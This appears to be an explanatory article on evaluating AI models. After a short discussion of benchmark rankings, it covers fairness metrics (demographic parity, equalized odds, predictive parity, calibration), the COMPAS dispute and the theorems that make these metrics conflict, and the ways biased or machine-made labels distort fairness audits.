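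GDPx is a set of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, that its makers consider especially valuable for AI. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but describe it as bad at software engineering. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that it also had the highest consistency score in Humanity's First Exam, 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on these two tests in the same month that it came well behind on Epoch's tasks.

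Rankings seem to hold when models are far apart, as Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were, and to depend on the task when they are close. A single index doesn't show this dependence. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down an earlier version of Epoch's index, on which GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. In software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Such changes in the order of the leading models don't refute Hardt, whose argument concerns models that differ enough for a test to separate them. But a general ranking is least useful for comparing the leading models, which are the ones most buyers are choosing between.

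A ranking also doesn't show whether any of the models is good enough to use. Fable 5.2 had the best average on Epoch's tasks but did not meet the standard on one of them, and in the Oxford study, even the best of three chatbots would have given a patient no advantage over a search engine. An organisation can use benchmarks to draw up a shortlist, then test two or three models on the same sample of its own tasks. The people who would receive the work can say which result they prefer and whether they would accept it. If they prefer one model's work 75% of the time, about 30 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but the same chance requires about 190 tasks if they prefer it 60% of the time.

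## Computing fairness metrics and choosing between them

A model can work well on average but badly for one group of people. To check for this, an evaluator fills in a separate two-by-two table for each group and compares a rate, such as the true positive rate, between the tables. A fairness metric is the difference or ratio between the groups' rates. A model that looks fair on one rate often looks unfair on another.

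### Five metrics on one table

Suppose a court uses a model to flag defendants who are likely to commit another crime within two years. An evaluator tests it on 100 people from each of two groups and treats the labels as correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended (TP) | 35 | 21 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend (FP) | 15 | 9 |
| Not flagged, reoffended (FN) | 15 | 9 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend (TN) | 35 | 61 |
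| Base rate | 50% | 30% |

In the formulas below, F = 1 means the model flagged the person, Y = 1 means the person reoffended, and S is the model's score. Each metric requires a probability to be the same in both groups.

| Metric | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Equal? | Needs true labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate, P(F = 1) | 50/100 = 50% | 30/100 = 30% | No | No |
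| Equal opportunity | True positive rate, P(F = 1 given Y = 1) | 35/50 = 70% | 21/30 = 70% | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | True positive rate and false positive rate, P(F = 1 given Y = 0) | 70% and 15/50 = 30% | 70% and 9/70 = 13% | No | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 given F = 1) | 35/50 = 70% | 21/30 = 70% | Yes | Yes |
| Calibration within groups | Share of positives at each score, P(Y = 1 given S) | 70% of flagged, 15/50 = 30% of others | 70% of flagged, 9/70 = 13% of others | No | Yes |

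The last row treats the flag as a score with two values. Among people the model did not flag, 30% of group A reoffended but 13% of group B did, so the same output means a different risk in each group. If a model gives scores from 1 to 10, the evaluator compares the groups at each of the ten scores. When the scores are probabilities, a stricter version of calibration also requires them to match the actual rates in each group, so that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% are positive.

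Evaluators usually also report the size of the gap. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite et al., 2025) defines the equalized odds gap as the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, which is 17 percentage points here. The demographic parity gap is 20 points, and the equal opportunity gap is zero.

Comparisons between studies can mislead if the studies call different outcomes positive. If the court's evaluator counted staying out of trouble as the positive outcome and release as the positive decision, equal opportunity would compare the share of people who stay out of trouble that the court releases in each group. That share is 70% in group A and 87% in group B, so the same model would fail equal opportunity, which it passes in the table.

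### The COMPAS dispute

Much of the current debate began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score, and among people who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have a low-risk score.

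Northpointe replied that the tool had similar positive predictive values for both groups, meaning that Black and white defendants with high-risk scores reoffended at similar rates. Other researchers found that the tool was also well calibrated by race.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct. Predictive values were similar for Black and white defendants at any high-risk cut-off of 4 or above, but false positive and false negative rates differed at all cut-offs. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. These labels come from criminal records, which may miss or overcount crime more in one group than in another.

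The gap in false positive rates matters if courts punish people for a high score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which everyone with a high-risk score gets a longer sentence. Among those who would not reoffend, the average sentences of the two groups then differ by the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high-risk score adds 12 months in the court example, people who would not reoffend serve an average of 3.6 extra months in group A and 1.5 in group B.

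### Why the metrics conflict

The conflict follows from the formula for positive predictive value in the first section. Solving that formula for the false positive rate, with p as a group's base rate, gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

In the court example, the positive predictive value and the true positive rate are both 0.70 in each group, so the second and third terms multiply to 0.30. With a base rate of 50%, the first term is 1 and the false positive rate is 30%. With a base rate of 30%, the first term is 0.43 and the false positive rate is 13%. At these base rates, neither false positive rate can change unless the positive predictive value or the true positive rate also changes.

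At the base rates in the COMPAS data, a tool with equal predictive values and equal true positive rates would have a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS had a higher true positive rate for Black defendants, which widened the gap.

The formula has two exceptions. If both groups have the same base rate, predictive value and true positive rate, they also have the same false positive rate. If the model never raises a false alarm, the false positive rate is zero in both groups whatever their base rates, even if the model misses some positive cases.

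Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores that are probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group, in the stricter sense.
- Positive people have the same average score in both groups.
- Negative people have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem says that a model can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of positive people in the group, so a group's average score equals its base rate. Let y be the average score of positive people and x that of negative people. Then

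p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

If two groups have different base rates but the same x and y, the equation can hold for both only when y is 1 and x is 0, which means that the model predicts everyone's outcome perfectly. Otherwise, at least one of the averages must differ between the groups. For example, if people with positive outcomes score 0.60 on average in both groups, people with negative outcomes must average 0.40 in a group with a base rate of 50% and 0.17 in a group with a base rate of 30%.

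### How far the theorems reach

Few evaluators need exact equality, so they need to know how large the conflict is when small gaps are acceptable. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their result: as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, a model can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The formula for the false positive rate is a more practical way to estimate the size of the conflict.

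| Base rates (A, B) | PPV (A, B) | TPR (A, B) | Resulting FPR (A, B) | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30% | 70%, 70% | 70%, 70% | 30.0%, 12.9% | 17.1 points |
| 32%, 30% | 70%, 70% | 70%, 70% | 14.1%, 12.9% | 1.3 points |
| 50%, 30% | 95%, 95% | 95%, 95% | 5.0%, 2.1% | 2.9 points |
| 50%, 30% | 75%, 65% | 65%, 75% | 21.7%, 17.3% | 4.4 points |

The conflict is small if the base rates are close or the model is very accurate. In the last row, which keeps the original base rates, allowing gaps of ten points in the other two metrics reduces the gap in false positive rates from 17 points to about 4. Whether three moderate gaps are better than one large one depends on how each kind of error affects people. A gap can also be small in percentage points but large as a ratio. In the third row, for example, actual negatives in group A are still more than twice as likely to be flagged.

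The theorems do not rule out every combination of metrics. The post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out that calibration within groups is compatible with equal error rates. Suppose a model gives only two scores in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 45 people at 78%, of whom 35 reoffend | 35 people at 60%, of whom 21 reoffend |
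| Lower score | 55 people at 27%, of whom 15 reoffend | 65 people at 14%, of whom 9 reoffend |

These scores are calibrated in both groups. If the court flags everyone who scores above 50%, the true positive rate is 70% and the false positive rate is 20% in both groups, so the model also satisfies equalized odds. It fails predictive parity, with positive predictive values of 78% and 60%. It also fails Kleinberg's conditions, because people who reoffend have an average score of 63% in group A and 46% in group B. Few models would satisfy both calibration and equalized odds by chance, but this example shows that calibration alone does not make error rates differ between groups.

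*On Fairness and Calibration* seems to contradict this by concluding that calibration is compatible with only one equal error rate, such as equal false negative rates. But its error rates, like those of Kleinberg and colleagues, are averages of scores and do not depend on a threshold. The paper also found that meeting even this weaker combination is no better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions. For example, in the group with better predictions, a developer could replace some people's scores with the group's base rate. The scores would stay calibrated, but those people's scores would no longer reflect their own records.

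### The objection from a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that unequal error rates are often no sign of unfairness. In their view, a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. The threshold should come from the costs of the two errors. If only errors have costs, flagging is worthwhile when

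risk ≥ cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

Chouldechova cites estimates that missing someone who will reoffend is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. These ratios would put the threshold from 28% down to about 6%.

A single threshold usually produces different error rates for different groups, because error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group. In the next example, both the base rate and the 50% threshold are the same for every group, and the model predicts each person's risk exactly.

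| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk half | 50 people at 70% | 50 people at 60% |
| Lower-risk half | 50 people at 10% | 50 people at 20% |
| Base rate | 40% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 35/40 = 88% | 30/40 = 75% |
| False positive rate | 15/60 = 25% | 20/60 = 33% |
| Positive predictive value | 35/50 = 70% | 30/50 = 60% |

Corbett-Davies and Goel call this effect infra-marginality. The error rates differ because they average over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it. To lower group B's false positive rate to 25%, the court would have to leave a quarter of the people with a 60% risk unflagged. Group B's true positive rate would then fall to 56%, and the court would treat people with the same risk differently.

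They do not consider calibration a sufficient test either. If 20% of borrowers in a neighbourhood default and a bank gives everyone there a risk score of 20%, the score is calibrated. But if the bank had looked at incomes and credit histories, it might have found that half of these people had a risk of 5% and the other half 35%. A bank that lends only to people with a risk score below 15% would reject all of them, and could use such coarse scores to avoid lending to a minority that lives there. American banks did something similar when they illegally refused loans by neighbourhood, a practice called redlining.

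Passing a calibration test is also weak evidence that the developer took special care. In *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt proved that in many settings ordinary training produces calibration within groups without anyone aiming for it. They also showed that the closer a score comes to the best possible predictions, the more strongly it violates criteria such as equalized odds.

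Checking calibration can still reveal a serious problem. In Broward County, fewer than 50% of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. A court that used one cut-off for both would detain some women who were less risky than men it released. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a fair model sometimes needs to include sex as an input, and note that Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women.

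*Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (Boddupalli, 2026) illustrates the disagreement about error rates with a model trained on 1.3 million loans from the American lender LendingClub. The model's calibration curves were nearly identical across income groups, but it caught 73% of defaults among people earning under $50,000 and 56% among those earning over $100,000. Boddupalli treats this gap as evidence of bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel would expect it if most high earners are low-risk, because a smaller share of the high earners who default would then score above the threshold.

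When Boddupalli removed income and interest rates from the model's inputs, the gap in true positive rates between low and high earners fell from 16.9 to 3.6 points. About three quarters of that reduction came from the model catching fewer defaults among low earners, and the rest from catching more among high earners. The true positive rate is also a poor guide to how the model treats borrowers who would repay. The false positive rate matters more to them, because a false alarm could stop them from getting a loan.

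The threshold argument assumes that an error does the same harm whoever suffers it. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different thresholds may be justified if, for example, detention does more harm in one community than in another. The argument also assumes that the risk estimates are good, and their spread depends partly on the data the developer collects. Group B's estimated risks in the example may be closer together because its members are harder to predict, or because the developer had better records for group A. The model could be perfectly calibrated in either case, so a gap in error rates is a good reason to check whether the model has worse information about one group.

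### What philosophers say fairness requires

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that calibration within groups is the only statistical criterion in this debate that might be a requirement of fairness. Hedden imagines people who each hold a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and a model that predicts heads for everyone whose coin has a chance above one half. No model could do better, and this one is fair because it uses only the coins' chances. But if people in two rooms have different mixtures of coins, the model's error rates and predictive values can differ between the rooms, even when the base rates are equal. Since a perfectly fair model can violate these criteria, Hedden concludes that fairness does not require them.

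A paper summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute agrees that the criteria are not necessary for every automated system but denies that the coin example applies to most systems in use today. It argues that the criteria remain relevant and may even be necessary for some of the most widely used systems. Unlike in the coin game, courts and lenders do not know anyone's true chance, so they cannot assume that a gap in error rates is harmless.

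Others doubt that even calibration is necessary. The chapter *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not consider an ordinary hiring decision unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and that there is no reason to hold algorithms to a different standard. Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that violating calibration between groups is discriminatory in some uses but not in others.

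The law professor Deborah Hellman argues that equal predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness is mainly about how the judge treats that person. She therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. If a court accepts three false positives for each missed reoffender in one group but only one in another, it may be giving less weight to the interests of innocent people in the first group. Hellman regards an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness but not proof of it.

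Hellman's measure can disagree with the usual error rates. In the court example, the ratio is 15 to 15 in group A and 9 to 9 in group B, which gives no cause for suspicion even though the false positive rates are 30% and 13%. In the example with exact risks, the ratio is 3 to 1 in group A and 2 to 1 in group B, although the court applied the same threshold to everyone. For COMPAS, ProPublica's figures imply roughly twice as many false alarms per missed reoffender among Black defendants as among white ones.

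Hedden and Hellman disagree less than they appear to. Hedden's argument is about what fairness requires, and it is compatible with treating a gap in error rates as evidence of unfairness. An evaluator can accept that fairness does not require equal error rates and still investigate when the rates are far apart.

### When metrics disagree about face recognition

Face recognition systems compare two photographs and decide whether they show the same person. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that the system accepts, and it corresponds to the false positive rate. The false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that the system rejects, and it corresponds to one minus the true positive rate.

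In a 2026 study, the testing company Fime and academic partners compared 19 fairness metrics for such systems under a range of conditions. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* reports that different metrics can lead to different conclusions and that the right one depends on the type of bias. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, describes the result as showing that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias. Fime sells testing services, so it has an interest in the subject being complicated, but simple arithmetic supports the conclusion. Consider two hypothetical systems:

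| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| False matches per 100,000 comparisons, group A | 1 | 20 |
| False matches per 100,000 comparisons, group B | 10 | 40 |
| Difference | 9 | 20 |
| Ratio | 10 | 2 |
| False non-match rate (A, B) | 2%, 5% | 2%, 2% |

System X has the smaller difference in false matches between the groups, while system Y has the smaller ratio and also looks fairer on false non-matches. But system X is less likely to mistake people in either group for someone else. An evaluator who reported only the ratio would favour system Y, even though it produces four times as many false matches for group B as system X does.

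Researchers have proposed several metrics that combine both error rates into one number. According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 calls for differences and ratios in both error rates for each group but prescribes no single metric. When there are many subgroups, someone must also choose how to combine their results. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond base metric* that evaluators often overlook this choice. For example, if the true positive rate is 80% in three subgroups and 60% in a fourth, the largest gap is 20 points, but the average gap across all six pairs is 10.

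Fairness results also depend on how the threshold is chosen. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) applies one threshold to all groups, as the standard recommends. Some older studies chose a separate threshold for each group to maximize its accuracy, which makes a system look fairer than it would be in an airport or a bank that uses one threshold for everybody.

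Whether false rejections or false matches matter more depends on the use. The FIDO Alliance's *Bias in Biometrics* describes a certification programme for remote identity checks that compares false rejections across skin tone, age and gender. This is sensible for people trying to open an account, but in a police search a false match can do far more harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit after a system matched his face to the suspect's. By March 2026, at least nine such wrongful arrests had been documented in the United States, mostly of Black people.

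Fairness metrics can seem to disagree when they don't. In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) tested a face recognition model on groups defined by the first letter of people's names and reported strong disagreement, with an index between 1.10 and 1.14. But in the study's table of results, accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate all rank the four groups in the same order from best to worst. The index may be high mainly because higher accuracy is better while a higher error rate is worse. The index's formula, applied to that table, gives 0.91 if accuracy and the error rates are scored in opposite directions and 0.02 if all three are scored in the same direction.

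### Choosing a metric

The choice depends on the decision the model supports, the cost of each error and how far the evaluator trusts the labels. It can be made in six steps:

1. Write down what happens to a person whom the model flags, and which outcome counts as positive.
2. Work out who bears the cost of a false positive and of a false negative, and check that the threshold reflects those costs.
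3. Ask whether the labels are equally accurate for every group. If they are not, every metric except demographic parity may mislead.
4. Choose the main metric and the largest acceptable gap before looking at the results.
5. Publish the two-by-two table for each group, so that readers can calculate other metrics, and give each gap as both a difference and a ratio.
6. If there is a gap, compare the groups' base rates, calibration and spread of scores, and find out whether the model has poorer information about one of them.

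| Situation | Metric to start with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A flag leads to a penalty, such as detention | False positive rate | It shows how often people who did nothing to deserve the penalty get it |
| A flag brings help, such as treatment | True positive rate (equal opportunity) | It shows how many people who need help are missed |
| Both errors do serious harm | Equalized odds | It compares both error rates |
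| Staff act on every flag in the same way | Predictive parity | It shows whether a flag is equally reliable for each group |
| Someone reads the score as a risk | Calibration within groups | It shows whether the same score means the same risk |
| The aim is a fair share of jobs or places, or the labels are untrustworthy | Demographic parity | It compares who is selected and needs no labels |

These are starting points, and more than one may apply. A judge who reads a score as a risk estimate needs it to be calibrated, but the false positive rate also matters to the defendants. Demographic parity avoids the problem of faulty labels because it doesn't measure whether the decisions are right.

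In the court example, a flag leads to detention, so the false positive rate is the natural choice of metric. It is 30% in one group and 13% in the other. Because the predictive values and true positive rates are equal, the different base rates account for the whole gap. The court still has to decide whether to detain so many people who would not reoffend. It could raise the threshold for everyone or use a milder measure, such as a reminder to appear. If it used the same flags to offer drug treatment, the true positive rate would matter more. That rate is 70% in both groups, so people who would otherwise reoffend would be equally likely to get the offer in either group.

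## How faulty labels distort fairness metrics

Every metric in the previous section except demographic parity compares a model's outputs with labels. Label bias is label error whose rate or direction differs between groups. It can cause these metrics to miss real unfairness or to indicate unfairness that doesn't exist.

Suppose a hospital tests two models on 1,000 patients from each of two groups, and 400 patients in each group are ill. The charts list all 400 in group A but only 300 in group B, because doctors missed the other 100. One model learned from charts with the same fault, and its predictions match the hospital's charts exactly. The other finds every ill patient.

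| Model | Metric | Group A | Group B, by the charts | Group B, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the charts | True positive rate | 100% | 300/300 = 100% | 300/400 = 75% |
| Copies the charts | False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copies the charts | Positive predictive value | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Finds every ill patient | True positive rate | 100% | 300/300 = 100% | 400/400 = 100% |
| Finds every ill patient | False positive rate | 0% | 100/700 = 14% | 0% |
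| Finds every ill patient | Positive predictive value | 100% | 300/400 = 75% | 100% |

Measured against the charts, the copying model satisfies equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity, although it misses a quarter of the ill patients in group B. The correct model appears to fail equalized odds and predictive parity.

The copying model's selection rates do differ, at 40% for group A and 30% for group B. But the charts and the flags would be the same if group B really had only 300 ill patients. In that case the copying model would be perfect, and the other model would be raising 100 false alarms. Only evidence from outside the charts can show how many patients in group B are ill.

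*Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in data on about 130,000 Americans. Each person had a score for how likely they were to sign up for a state agency's services, and the researchers set the true label to positive for scores of 0.5 or more. They then created label bias by requiring 0.7 for Black people and only 0.3 for white people. When the researchers made the groups' true base rates equal, all six fairness metrics showed the least bias in the data without label bias. With the original base rates, 12% for Black people and 54% for white people, all six showed substantial bias even without label bias, and most barely changed when the researchers added it.

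### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes the best-known case of label bias, which comes from American health care. A hospital used an algorithm to choose patients for a care management programme that gives extra help to people with serious health needs. The algorithm predicted each patient's health spending from insurance claims and did not use race. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending qualified directly, and those above the 55th could join after consulting their clinician.

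The algorithm predicted spending well for both Black and white patients, so an evaluator who checked calibration against spending would have found little wrong. But Black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. Black Americans have less access to care, so less money is spent on them at the same level of illness. Because the algorithm predicted spending accurately, it gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients, and Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

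To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified directly from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, reanalysed the case with synthetic data released by Obermeyer's team. They trained a new model to predict spending without using race. At the same score, white patients had higher spending and Black patients had more chronic conditions. A developer who trusted the spending labels would conclude that the model overestimated Black patients' needs, and might add race as an input to correct this. When the researchers added race, the two groups' spending at the 55th percentile became equal, but the gap in chronic conditions grew. The change had lowered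 Black patients' scores, so they had to be even sicker to reach the cut-off.

A second proxy label can expose this kind of bias if it relates to the target in the same way for every group. Mhasawade and colleagues show that if the target causes such a proxy, as illness leads to a diagnosis, a calibration gap on the proxy implies a gap on the target. Finding no gap on the proxy is weaker evidence, because a noisy proxy can hide a gap on the target. In their simulations, the noisier of two unbiased proxies showed a smaller gap.

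The method depends on knowing which proxy to trust. The researchers treat recorded chronic conditions as an unbiased measure of health, but doctors can record only the conditions they find. If Black patients see doctors less often, their charts probably miss more of their illnesses, and the real gap in health is larger than the study suggests.

### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

The COMPAS dispute concerned how well a tool predicted reoffending, but the labels recorded arrests. Police may arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites limited evidence that this is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime. The evidence of unequal enforcement is much stronger for drug crime. White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to say in surveys that they use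 or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

Researchers cannot correct the defendants' labels, because they don't know who reoffended without being caught. Fogliato and colleagues therefore use a sensitivity analysis to see how much label bias would overturn a finding. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume no false arrests and complete records for Black defendants. The only unknown is then α, the share of white defendants who reoffended without being arrested.

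In the COMPAS data, setting α to 12% makes the true reoffending rates of the two groups equal. This case matters because a common defence of COMPAS attributes the gaps in its error rates to different base rates. If 390 of 1,000 white defendants were rearrested and another 120 (12%) reoffended without an arrest, the true error rates would depend on how many of those 120 the tool had flagged.

| Unrecorded reoffenders that the tool flagged | False positive rate | True positive rate | Positive predictive value |
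|---|---|---|---|
| Rates according to the arrest records | 23% | 52% | 59% |
| None | 140/490 = 29% | 203/510 = 40% | 203/343 = 59% |
| 48 of 120 (40%) | 92/490 = 19% | 251/510 = 49% | 251/343 = 73% |
| All | 20/490 = 4% | 323/510 = 63% | 323/343 = 94% |

Black defendants had higher false positive and true positive rates than white defendants. The actual gap in false positive rates is smaller than the recorded one only if the tool flagged fewer than 23% of the unrecorded white reoffenders. The gap in true positive rates is smaller only if it flagged more than 52% of them. Both can't be true, so at least one gap is wider than recorded, and both are if the tool flagged between 23% and 52%. The tool's error rates would therefore still be unequal even if both groups offended at the same rate. The recorded false positive rate for Black defendants was nearly twice the white rate of 23%, so even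 the highest possible white rate, 29%, leaves a large gap.

COMPAS's calibration is also sensitive to label bias. With arrests as labels, the tool passed a standard test of calibration by race. If 4% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, it could fail the test, depending on those defendants' scores. At 7%, it would fail whatever their scores were. In another version of the test, 20 such defendants were enough to make it fail if all of them had a score of 8. A failed test shows only that a difference is statistically detectable, so 20 people may change the result without much changing what the scores mean in practice.

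The analysis can also cast doubt on a finding of unfairness. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders compared with Black offenders. (One passage states the opposite, but only overestimation fits the rest of the analysis.) Of 31,607 white offenders, 13,552 were recorded as reoffending. If another 1,001 reoffended without being arrested, the score could be calibrated. Those 1,001 would be 6.9% of all white reoffenders, a modest share given the evidence on drug arrests. If a state lowered white offenders' risk scores to correct the apparent unfairness, it might therefore introduce a bias.

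A weakness of this approach is that it can rule out very little. Measured against arrest records, the AUROC for white defendants was about 0.69. With α at 12%, the true value could be anywhere from 0.51 (almost useless) to 0.84 (good). Narrowing the range requires assumptions about who escapes arrest, and surveys of self-reported offences may help to support those assumptions.

### How fragile each metric is

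*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) presents software that runs such analyses for many metrics and kinds of bias. The user specifies which variables influence which and sets a limit on the share of wrong labels. The program then searches for the lowest and highest values of the metric consistent with the data. For COMPAS, it reproduced the earlier bounds.

It also showed the effect of assuming that, within a group, every reoffender is equally likely to escape arrest, whatever their age or criminal history. If there are also no false arrests, the reoffenders on record are a random sample of all reoffenders in the group, so the true positive rate calculated from the records is correct. The possible ranges for the false positive rate and positive predictive value also become much narrower. The assumption fails in the hospital example because the copying model misses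 exactly the patients whom the doctors missed.

Fawkes and colleagues then examined 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to study fairness. They looked for proxy labels, missing cases and policies that change the outcome, such as a bank's choice of interest rate, which affects who defaults. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. The researchers trained three types of model to satisfy various fairness metrics and calculated how large the true gaps could be.

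Demographic parity, which uses no labels, was the most robust metric, and predictive parity was the most fragile. Equalized odds was more fragile than the false positive rate or true positive rate alone, because it takes the larger of the gaps in those two rates. On a dataset about income, the equalized odds gap could reach its mathematical maximum with up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing, because a small share of all labels can be a large share of one group's positive cases.

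These are worst cases, in which the program puts every error where it distorts the fairness metric most. Real errors are unlikely to fall that way, so a model with a wide range may still be fair, but the data alone can't establish that it is.

### Labels made by another model

Expert labels are expensive, so many medical image collections combine a few expert labels with many produced by a model. Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, tested how this affects a fairness audit. They used 1,254 MRI scans of the neck, about 40% of which had labels reviewed by radiologists. They trained a model to outline the vertebrae and discs and scored it with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between two outlines on a scale from 0 to 1.

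On 76 test scans, the model's outlines scored 0.897 against the expert labels and 0.973 against labels from another model. Both models had been trained partly on the same expert labels, so they had similar tendencies, and their outlines matched each other more closely than they matched the experts' labels.

Each scan in the collection comes with only one kind of label, so Juni and colleagues had to create the machine-made labels for this comparison. The collection's own machine-made labels appear to inflate scores by about as much. The model averaged 0.947 on the full test set of 228 scans, which has some scans labelled each way. That implies a score of about 0.972 on the 152 scans with machine-made labels.

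The choice of labels also changed the fairness result. None of 63 tests found a statistically significant difference by sex, race or age with expert labels, but 11 did with machine-made labels, all for age. Yet the gap between the best and worst age groups was smaller with the machine-made labels, at 0.6 points instead of 2.7. An auditor who reported only statistical significance would have flagged a difference too small to matter to patients.

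The researchers say a small gap was easier to detect because scores varied about four times less within each age group. This explanation is probably incomplete, because the gap shrank by a similar factor and the test they used for age depends only on the order of the scores. The machine-made labels must therefore also have ranked patients more consistently by age. The 11 results also overlap heavily because they come from similar metrics and two ways of dividing the same 76 patients by age.

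Machine-made labels can also exaggerate a gap between groups. Juni and colleagues cite an earlier breast MRI study in which such labels were biased against one group and lowered the ratio between two groups' success rates from 0.87 to 0.82. Auditors commonly suspect discrimination when this ratio is below 0.80.

### Correct labels from the wrong sample

A fairness metric can be wrong even if every label is right, because the labelled cases may not represent each group equally well. Suppose a model catches 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones in both groups, and half of each group's cases are severe. Its true positive rate is then 70% in both. If half of the labelled cases in group A are severe but 80% of those in group B are, the evaluator will calculate rates of 70% and 82% and report a gap of 12 percentage points that doesn't exist.

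In *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues propose a correction that uses a second, unlabelled sample, representative of the people the model will be used on. They assume that both samples contain the same subtypes of positive and negative cases in different proportions. The method estimates these proportions and gives more weight to labelled cases from subtypes that are too rare in the labelled data. In the example, each severe case in group B would count 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each mild one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times, which restores the rate of 70%.

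On artificial data with the most distorted samples, uncorrected fairness metrics were off by 0.25 to 0.4 on average. Corrected metrics had much smaller errors, which grew only slightly as the distortion increased. The test favoured the method, because the artificial data followed its assumptions and the researchers supplied the true number of subtypes.

One version of the method works even if the labelled cases don't record people's group. The researchers used it on MutPred2, a tool that predicts whether a genetic variant causes disease. The labelled variants came from a patient database that often omits ancestry, and the unlabelled ones came from a survey of the general population. The largest estimated gaps between Europeans and other ancestry groups were about one percentage point in the true positive rate and two points in positive predictive value. Nobody has the labels needed to check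 these estimates. The method also assumes the existing labels are correct, so it can't correct label bias.

### Biased labels in training

The copying model in the hospital example was unfair because it learned from biased labels. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared this problem with a more familiar one, a shortage of training data from a disadvantaged group. In the data used to develop the models, they changed positive labels in that group to negative in some runs and removed some or all of the group's cases in others. They left the test labels unchanged. The table shows how many percentage points the group's true positive rate was below the other group's in five of their eight comparisons.

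| Dataset and disadvantaged group | No change | 20% of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed | Group removed from training | AUROC for guessing the group from the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), women | 8 | 21 | 55 | 21 | 0.93 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), women | 1 | 9 | 48 | 6 | 1.00 |
| German (credit), people aged 25 or under | 7 | 10 | 25 | 6 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 17 | 21 | 15 | 16 | 0.69 |
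| Folktables (employment), non-white people | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 0.68 |

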